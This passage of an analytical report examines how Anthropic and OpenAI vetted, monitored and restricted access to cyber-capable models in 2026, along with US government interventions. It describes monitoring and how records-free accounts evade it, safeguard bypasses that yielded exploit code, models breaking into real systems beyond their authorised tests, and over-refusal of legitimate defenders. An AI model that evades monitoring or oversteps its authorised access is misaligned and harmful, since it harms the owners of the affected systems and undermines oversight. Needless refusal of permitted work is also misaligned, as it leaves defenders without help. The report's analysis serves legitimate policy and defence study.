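The slow repairs weaken part of Anthropic's case for a head start. In open-source software, maintainers had patched only 629 of the reported flaws by November, when GPT-5.5 had been on sale for six months. The head start probably helped partners such as Mozilla more, because they had staff to repair their own code. That supports Anthropic's decision to start with large software makers more than its decision to scan 1,000 open-source projects at once.

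OpenAI's case is also weaker if its thousands of verified defenders search the same popular projects, because they would find many of the same flaws and report them to the same few maintainers. Wider access is easier to justify for organisations with private code. Nobody outside a hospital can search the program that a contractor wrote for it, so duplicate reports are unlikely, and the hospital can have the program repaired without waiting for a volunteer. The Claude Security results support this, but the 2,100 repairs came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so they are evidence for wide access to good models but only weak evidence for wide access to restricted ones.

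A patch may also take a long time to reach users. Developers sometimes fix a project's main code but leave the flaw in a version that people use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses this problem. The public fix can then help an attacker. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that projects need to release fixes faster because AI agents can build exploits from such public clues.

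Anthropic's dashboard counts software makers' patches but not installations, so it doesn't show how many systems the 629 patches protect. More patches also mean more work for the organisations that install them. A water utility with 40 updates waiting for its next maintenance weekend gains little if someone finds another flaw in the same software. It would gain more from help deciding which updates are urgent and testing whether they will interrupt the water supply. OpenAI's Blue tier already covers checking patches, so the utility could get that help without a model that writes exploits.

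## Whether vetting and monitoring can keep these tools from attackers

If someone stole a water utility's account, a permissive model would work as well for them as for the utility's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to prevent this with the same six layers of protection, though the details differ.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie, or business registration details | Identity verification, or a separate review for large customers |
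| Legal promises | Programme terms; testers confirm that someone authorises each test | Legal declarations and a Cyber Abuse Policy |
| Security rules for the customer | Rules on logins, keys and devices that get stricter by tier | Hardware security keys for individual accounts |
| Refusals and filters | Fewer blocks in higher tiers, some blocks for everyone | No system-level filters in Blue, a more permissive model in Red |
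| Monitoring | Records kept for 30 days, with exemptions | Monitoring, with possible limits where OpenAI keeps no records |
| Withdrawal | At any time, at Anthropic's discretion | Lower tier or removal |

### Identity checks and promises

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical document such as a passport, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the ID images, which Anthropic can view when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under an invented name, but they can't catch a criminal with a clean record.

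Anthropic also leaves the vetting of most users in a large organisation to their employer. It verifies the organisation and the person who applies, but an administrator can then add colleagues without a new application, up to the tier's limit. In the two higher tiers, these colleagues must belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must declare that it does background checks.

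Applicants also make legal promises. Under OpenAI's rules, they may use the models only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share or resell their access. Criminals can make these promises and break them, so the promises are more useful against careless insiders and security firms that might test more systems than a client has authorised. They also let the company close an account without proving a crime.

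Both companies tell members to keep internal security work separate from the products members offer their customers. If a firm ran a public chatbot from its approved workspace, any visitor might be able to use a model with fewer refusals without being vetted.

### Security rules for the customer

Stolen accounts are a danger even if every applicant is honest. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds malware protection and a single managed login for all services.

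Anthropic mostly relies on the organisation's word that it follows these rules, but Anthropic's developer console can enforce some of them. For example, a workspace with Defense Access stays inactive if its API keys last longer than seven days. This limit means a stolen key stops working within a week, but the PaperCut attacker needed only about two days to break into 440 systems.

Since September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Users need these small devices to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. The keys don't help much if malicious software is running on the user's computer after login.

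### Refusals and filters

OpenAI explains that Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests but doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, so Blue members still get many refusals on advanced work.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and reads the browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses with or without the filters, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complies.

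Anthropic lifts some blocks for approved users and keeps others for everyone. For example, it forbids any user's request that states a malicious intent, but an attacker can avoid stating it. Outside testers have also got past the safeguards of leading models.

### Monitoring and the records it needs

Some attacks can be spotted only by looking at many requests together. In the clinic example, a thief might use one account to ask how the login page works, another to write a script that downloads numbered files, and a third to sort medical records by name. Each request on its own could come from an honest programmer. Someone who saw all three, with the same clinic's address in each, would have good reason to investigate.

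A company needs records to make such connections. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept requests and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days since 9 June, even for most business customers that previously had zero data retention. By default, no employee can read them. If an automatic system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

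The need for records also explains why OpenAI said in April that it might limit permissive models under zero data retention. Its automatic checks can still examine each request, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. If the model is also permissive, little remains to stop a dishonest user who has passed the identity check.

In April Anthropic was stricter still, as *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its first verification programme, excluded organisations with zero data retention unless they made separate arrangements.

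By August the companies disagreed about how to monitor their strongest general models. Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI did not follow, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across requests while the data stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't see the content.

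Anthropic has been developing a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which the data also stays with the customer but the warnings go directly to the customer's own staff. This should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the employer will want to stop the thief. It would work badly if the customer were dishonest, unless Anthropic also acted on the warnings. OpenAI's version seems better in that case because OpenAI gets its own signal and can close the account.

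Anthropic's system was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, some organisations exempt from the 30-day rule can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without leaving records with Anthropic. That may be reasonable for a bank with a large security team, but an account that leaves no records would be especially valuable to a thief.

### Withdrawal of access

Withdrawing access works only after somebody has noticed a problem. In August OpenAI removed access from individual Blue accounts affected by a technical issue in its verification process, which it called "our error". OpenAI says that it fixed the issue and invited users to verify again, with no guarantee of approval.

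The notice does not give the number of accounts or describe the fault, but it suggests that the process had approved people without checking them properly. It contains no accusations of misuse. Honest researchers still lost a tool they may have relied on. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn or explain a verification result, and the company does not normally allow retries or appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days.

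### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-known failure was in the programme with the fewest members. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

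Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence at the time that the access had reached its core systems or gone beyond that vendor.

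The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so the harm may have been small, and filters looking for cyberattacks would have had little to flag. Anthropic's careful choice of partners could not prevent the breach because the group got in through a supplier. Anthropic's statement refers to a report, which suggests but doesn't prove that the company learned of the access from journalists after two weeks. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes the breach as part of the background to the White House's objection to a wider rollout.

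Less is publicly known about misuse through approved accounts. Anthropic says it saw substantial evidence of attempted misuse over several months in 2026, and that some cases involved stolen or misappropriated logins from business customers. It does not say whether any of those customers had access to a permissive model.

### Fifty organisations can mean thousands of accounts

Suppose again that attackers control one account in a thousand, this time counting stolen accounts as well. If each account has the same chance *p* of being controlled by an attacker (here 0.1%), independently of the others, the chance that attackers control at least one of *n* accounts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

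| Organisations | Accounts in each | Total accounts | Expected bad accounts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 5 | 99% |

A programme with 50 organisations looks very safe if each has one user, but with 100 users each it almost certainly has at least one bad account. Limiting users per organisation therefore reduces the risk in a way that limiting organisations alone does not. The last row uses the number of organisations in Project Glasswing in June and Anthropic's present limit of 25 users for Specialized Access.

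Better vetting would help, but the companies would need to cut the risk for each account from 0.1% to 0.001% to bring the chance of at least one bad account among 5,000 down to about 5%. No ID check can do that, because a thief could still break into an approved user's laptop later.

Monitoring limits how long attackers can use an account. If attackers use five accounts in a year and each stays open for 30 days, they have 150 days of access. If monitoring finds each account within a day, they have at most five days. Some attackers need only a few hours, so monitoring would have to be very fast to stop them.

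The formula leaves out mistakes that affect many accounts at once. The fault in OpenAI's verification process was apparently one, and a contractor with access to a shared system could cause another. Such mistakes make it more likely that a programme has either no bad accounts or many, so a company that finds a bad account should check whether the same fault let in others.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

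The companies' difficulty is keeping attackers out without also refusing legitimate users. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, published in April, the security practitioner Helton (2026) described being blocked after asking Claude for help with new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. That is one anecdote, but Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from leading models. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was for vetted users, completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced test requests, and researchers complained about it.

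Delays can do as much harm as refusals. Even if Anthropic meets its two-day target for Defense Access, a hospital that applies on the day of an attack will probably get its answer too late.

To compare the two kinds of mistake, suppose a company admits 1,000 people, one of whom is an attacker. Admitting them all does more good than harm if the 999 defenders together prevent more harm than the attacker adds. If the attacker broke into 395 organisations, as in the PaperCut campaign, and could not have done so without the restricted model, the defenders would have to prevent roughly one comparable break-in for every two or three defenders admitted.

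People who repair widely used software could easily do that, but those who each look after one small website probably could not. This supports Anthropic's early preference for defenders who protect many others, at least for the strongest tools.

Quick, automatic checks are good enough for Daybreak Blue because it gives attackers so little extra help. Daybreak Red and Red Team Access need much stricter checks, even if that makes some honest testers wait.

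Monitoring also makes mistakes. Suppose a system monitors 5,000 accounts, five of which belong to attackers. It catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the honest users. Of the 54 flagged accounts, 50 belong to honest users. If the company automatically closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 12 defenders for each attacker.

This is a strong reason to have a person review a flag before closing an account, unless the danger is immediate. Anthropic's programme requires human review by default, and access through Amazon Bedrock is limited because Bedrock does not yet support such review. Under OpenAI's private system, a customer can appeal by choosing to share the relevant material, which means giving up some privacy to prove its innocence.

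### Results without access to the model

On 21 August Anthropic described a third option besides refusal and direct access. The user gets a result, such as a patch or a security alert, but never gives the model instructions. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because an attacker can try to steer the model towards harmful work.

Claude Security, for example, gives the customer a list of flaws, each with a type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve each patch, and any further work on it uses the models the customer already had.

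This suits routine jobs with a predictable result, such as scanning a hospital's private software or sorting security alerts. It also suits organisations with nobody trained to direct a powerful model. In October Anthropic was only collecting expressions of interest from companies that wanted to build such products for defensive work. By early December it was accepting applications, provided that the companies kept records.

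Results-only access rules out authorised attacks, exploit writing and most open-ended research. Someone following an intruder through a network can't predict every question they will need to ask, so a fixed product would be a poor substitute for a model they can question as they go. Results-only access may also withhold the working exploit that would prove a flaw is urgent, as it did with the FreeBSD flaw. In principle, though, a product could test the exploit without revealing it and report only whether it worked.

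Some risk remains, because a list of unpatched flaws is valuable to an attacker. Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, but an attacker might submit stolen code or a copy of an open-source program, then ask a different model to write the exploit. Results-only access makes that extra step necessary, which is a real obstacle when the flaw is hard to exploit but a small one when it resembles the missing check in the clinic's program.

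### When the model itself breaks in

Checks on users don't address the risk that a model will attack the wrong system while doing authorised work. OpenAI's models did this to Hugging Face during internal tests in the summer. Willison (2026), in *5th August 2026*, links to OpenAI's account of two more cases, at AISI and the testing company Irregular. Irregular had connected a test to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into a real website whose address matched the target's invented name.

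On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In September OpenAI apologised to Australia and named four agencies that its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

Irregular was a professional tester that OpenAI already knew, so a stricter identity check would have made no difference. Isolated test networks, narrow permissions and a review of risky actions before they run are more likely to help. In August OpenAI was "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers who use its coding tool, Codex, to turn on such a review, but did not require it.

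## Who should decide who gets access

Every access scheme turns away some honest defenders and lets in some attackers. Whoever runs the scheme decides how many mistakes of each kind to accept, but other people suffer most of the damage, such as a hospital that waited too long for access to a model, or one that a thief used the model to attack. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all made some of these decisions, and they often disagreed about who should make them.

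### Three ways of choosing

Suppose the company that sells the clinics' test-results program has 12 employees and 3,000 customers. Its chance of getting access to a restricted model depends on who decides and how.

If an AI company picks the most important organisations, as Anthropic did in April, a company that serves 3,000 clinics will almost certainly miss out. There was a good case for choosing that way at first. Anthropic knew better than anyone what Mythos Preview could do, no law made anyone else responsible for choosing, and its staff could pick 50 organisations faster than they could write and test a fair set of rules. When defenders' lead may last only months, the first weeks of access do more good at a company whose software protects 100 million people than at the smaller one. But an organisation that Anthropic passed over had no published standard to appeal to. Liverton Security,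 a security vendor, reports that curl's Daniel Stenberg noticed that the first group left out many projects the internet depends on.

If the AI company publishes criteria and takes applications, the clinics' supplier can read the rules, buy the security keys and apply. The best reason for choosing this way is that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic needs to know in advance that 3,000 clinics depend on the supplier's program. The people who know which obscure programs matter are mostly the people who make and use them. Published rules also make favouritism easier to spot, since two similar applicants who get different answers can compare them. But the AI company still writes the rules and can change them when it likes.

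A government could choose who gets access, or let the companies choose but keep a veto. Its intelligence agencies know about attacks that no company sees, it can hold every developer to the same standard, and voters can remove it. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found the risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. However, that power is much narrower than the power to approve customers one by one.

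The independent body Anthropic suggested in April would deal more directly with conflicts of interest, because it would have no model to sell. It would bring public and private organisations together to run large cybersecurity projects. It would also need early access to each model, staff who could judge it, and funding from outside the companies concerned. Setting that up would probably take longer than the few months a restricted model stays ahead, so the body might help with later models but could hardly have chosen the first users of Mythos Preview.

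OpenAI's proposed government-led hub would not choose users at all. OpenAI would go on deciding whom to admit, with better information.

### The White House objection

At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of about 120, but the White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, attributes the opposition to the potential for misuse and a shortage of computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the concern about computing power. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and feared that new users would limit the government's own access to the model.

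Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint". Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* also quotes the company as saying it was discussing additional participants with the government.

Anthropic was asking for wider access than the government wanted, which complicates the contrast journalists were drawing that same week between a cautious Anthropic and an open-handed OpenAI. The episode also exposed a problem with letting a government decide who gets access. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, so the White House was ruling on other people's requests for something it wanted for itself.

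On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, over twice the number the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. It is not clear why the objection no longer applied. Extra computing power is a possible but not very likely explanation, because The Decoder reported that Anthropic's new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to add capacity.

Negotiation seems more likely. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind a new executive order on AI security, which would mean the work began around 21 April, about a week before the objection became public. President Trump signed the order a few hours after Anthropic announced the expansion, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. The order gave the government a role in choosing future partners,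 which may have made officials more comfortable with a larger group.

A separate dispute made this harder. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in April other agencies had to ask whether they were allowed to use Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports.

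### What the June order requires

Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The main change was to how long the government could have a model to itself. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days.

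The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
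3. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners that get early access.

CyberScoop describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but in the text they come before the release to partners, which is usually earlier. Defenders such as the Glasswing partners could therefore wait up to a month longer for each new model. That is nearly twice the 16 days that OpenAI needed in April to release a roughly comparable model.

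The order also addressed the needs of the defenders OpenAI was worried about. It told the cybersecurity agency CISA to make security tools, including the covered models where appropriate, easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches matter most, which could spare maintainers many duplicate reports. For funding, the order only asked officials whether existing grants could support people who develop AI tools for detecting flaws, although flaws are already being found much faster than they are repaired.

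The section on new models does not authorise a compulsory licence, so companies still formally decided when to release a model and to whom.

### The export order and GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department issued the export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order. It barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later confirmed that it had switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Mythos Preview was not affected.

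The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described this as making a cyber weapon operable, and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and later reported that all eight of the other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the ban kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model.

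Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

By then the government had also intervened at OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

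| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the new models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5), chosen partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce allows limited use of Mythos 5 | About 100 organisations |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public |
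| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | The public |

For almost two weeks, OpenAI was offering its newest model to fewer organisations than Anthropic had chosen in April. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and said it should not become "the long-term default".

### Whether "voluntary" means voluntary

When OpenAI announced the public release, a White House official denied that the government had approved it, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That is correct as a description of the June order. But if Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic had refused a request from officials and an export ban had followed. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later, so it had good reason to take it seriously. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration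 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument from the left, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute likewise told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime".

The legal basis for the ban is also uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce probably relied on the rules it uses to stop sales of advanced chips to China. If so, this is the first time those rules have been used to control access to an AI model. They plausibly cover a model's weights, but it is much less clear that they cover someone abroad using a model on an American server. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to this kind of remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

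Most of the critics think government should have some power. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision, courts could review it and Congress could overrule it. Anthropic said on the day of the June ban that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The ban had no published standard, so Anthropic could not have known beforehand that it would lose the right to sell the model over a weakness of this size.

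### A framework that most companies can't read

The government finished the voluntary framework in early August and briefed invited companies on it, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 4 August, describes parts of it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. The text was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

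The government has good reason to classify the tests, because they could show attackers which methods it fears most. The case for keeping the rules for becoming a trusted partner secret seems weaker. The clinics' supplier can't apply if it isn't allowed to read the criteria, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is choosing fairly. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and withholds it from the Democrats. Nobody has accused the government of doing this, but a secret list would keep the public from finding out if it did.

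Small AI developers complain that they may have to deal with rules that only their largest competitors have seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) calls this a benefit to the established companies. Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing may know too little about the review to volunteer for it, which would defeat the framework's purpose.

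The framework doesn't cover open models. Officials would have struggled to include them usefully, since several of the best are Chinese. But if open models are about six months behind, a government review can control access to a given level of ability for only about that long.

### Other countries

Foreign hospitals, banks and governments depend on much of the same software as American ones, but they had little say in who got the models. The partners Anthropic named in April were mostly large American companies. The British government was an early exception, because AISI tested Mythos Preview that month, though testing the model's abilities did not in itself fix British systems. OpenAI was still briefing the other Five Eyes governments and had set no date for allied access.

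Many other countries got their first chance at access with Anthropic's June expansion. Ten days later, the export ban cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newer models. When Commerce began to relax the ban on 26 June, a group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners and some domestic ones. It announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both newer models.

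The interruption was short, but a hospital in Lyon now had to consider that a decision in Washington might disable its security tools on a Friday evening. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that some foreign governments began to doubt that they could depend on American models. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that the ban strengthened demands in many countries for "AI sovereignty", meaning less reliance on foreign AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the "arbitrary" withdrawal of the best models from foreign users undermined the government's own programme for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

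OpenAI was probably not a safer supplier, although it was expanding its partnerships abroad in the same weeks. The same government restricted GPT-5.6, which delayed OpenAI's foreign customers too. An organisation that wants a model nobody can withdraw has to run an open-weight one, which will be some months behind.

Officials had not made clear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the August framework. The EU declined to comment to Axios and the UK did not respond, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). In October, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. The framework has not prevented all foreign access, because OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine in September and extended its programme to NATO later in the autumn. But both arrangements depend on the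 goodwill of one company and one government, neither of which answers to Ukrainian or European voters.

### Whether the AI companies pick winners

The security industry's main worry about gatekeepers is their effect on competition. In its June article calling the two companies "kingmakers", Axios argued that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start. CyberScoop's sources say that Netskope and Rubrik, which sell cloud and data security, joined them in June. A start-up competing with any of these firms had to explain to customers why it was using a weaker model.

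Outsiders couldn't judge whether Anthropic had chosen fairly, because it declined to name the organisations it added in June, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since attackers would learn from a published list whose accounts to steal. But without one, rejected firms couldn't show that a less deserving competitor had been given access.

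How much this harmed competition depends on how far ahead the restricted model was. A start-up that needed a model to find flaws could buy GPT-5.5 from late April and lose fairly little. Firms that test their customers' defences also need exploits, and Anthropic's lead in writing those lasted longer. So the chosen firms probably had a real advantage for a few months, perhaps enough to win some contracts but not to decide who dominates the industry. In the long run, a bigger concern is that Anthropic and OpenAI sell security products themselves. When a firm that builds code scanners applies for access to a model, it has to describe its plans to the maker of a competing product, Claude Security or Codex Security.

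Government selection wouldn't remove this problem. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June while others had to wait, so the Commerce Department, rather than Anthropic, was deciding who had the advantage during that time. Published criteria help more, because a start-up that meets them has a claim to the same model CrowdStrike gets.

### What each of them stood to gain

Each company's policy also suited its business. Restricting Mythos Preview brought Anthropic enormous publicity and close relationships with some of the world's largest technology buyers. If the White House was right that Anthropic had limited computing power, the restriction also kept the company from selling more than it could supply. By late June, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and its latest valuation was over $900 billion (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos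 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

OpenAI's specialised model was less capable than Anthropic's in April, so OpenAI risked less by offering it widely and could benefit more from presenting Anthropic's caution as elitism. Every hospital or county office that joins Daybreak is also a possible long-term customer. Axios observed that selective access lets both companies charge for dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

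These motives are a reason to check each company's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue by keeping its best model from the public for nine weeks, and its attempt to add 70 organisations is hard to explain if it mainly wanted to look exclusive. OpenAI's belief in wide access fits its commercial interests, but the company was also right to say that Project Glasswing left out many weak defenders.

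The government had interests too. It wanted Mythos for its own agencies, was fighting Anthropic in court, and was trying to promote American AI abroad. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which made it harder to believe that officials had considered only the technical evidence.

Applicants can't remove these decision-makers' self-interest, but they could challenge a self-serving decision more easily if they received written reasons and could appeal to someone outside the organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic each still make the final decision in their own programmes.
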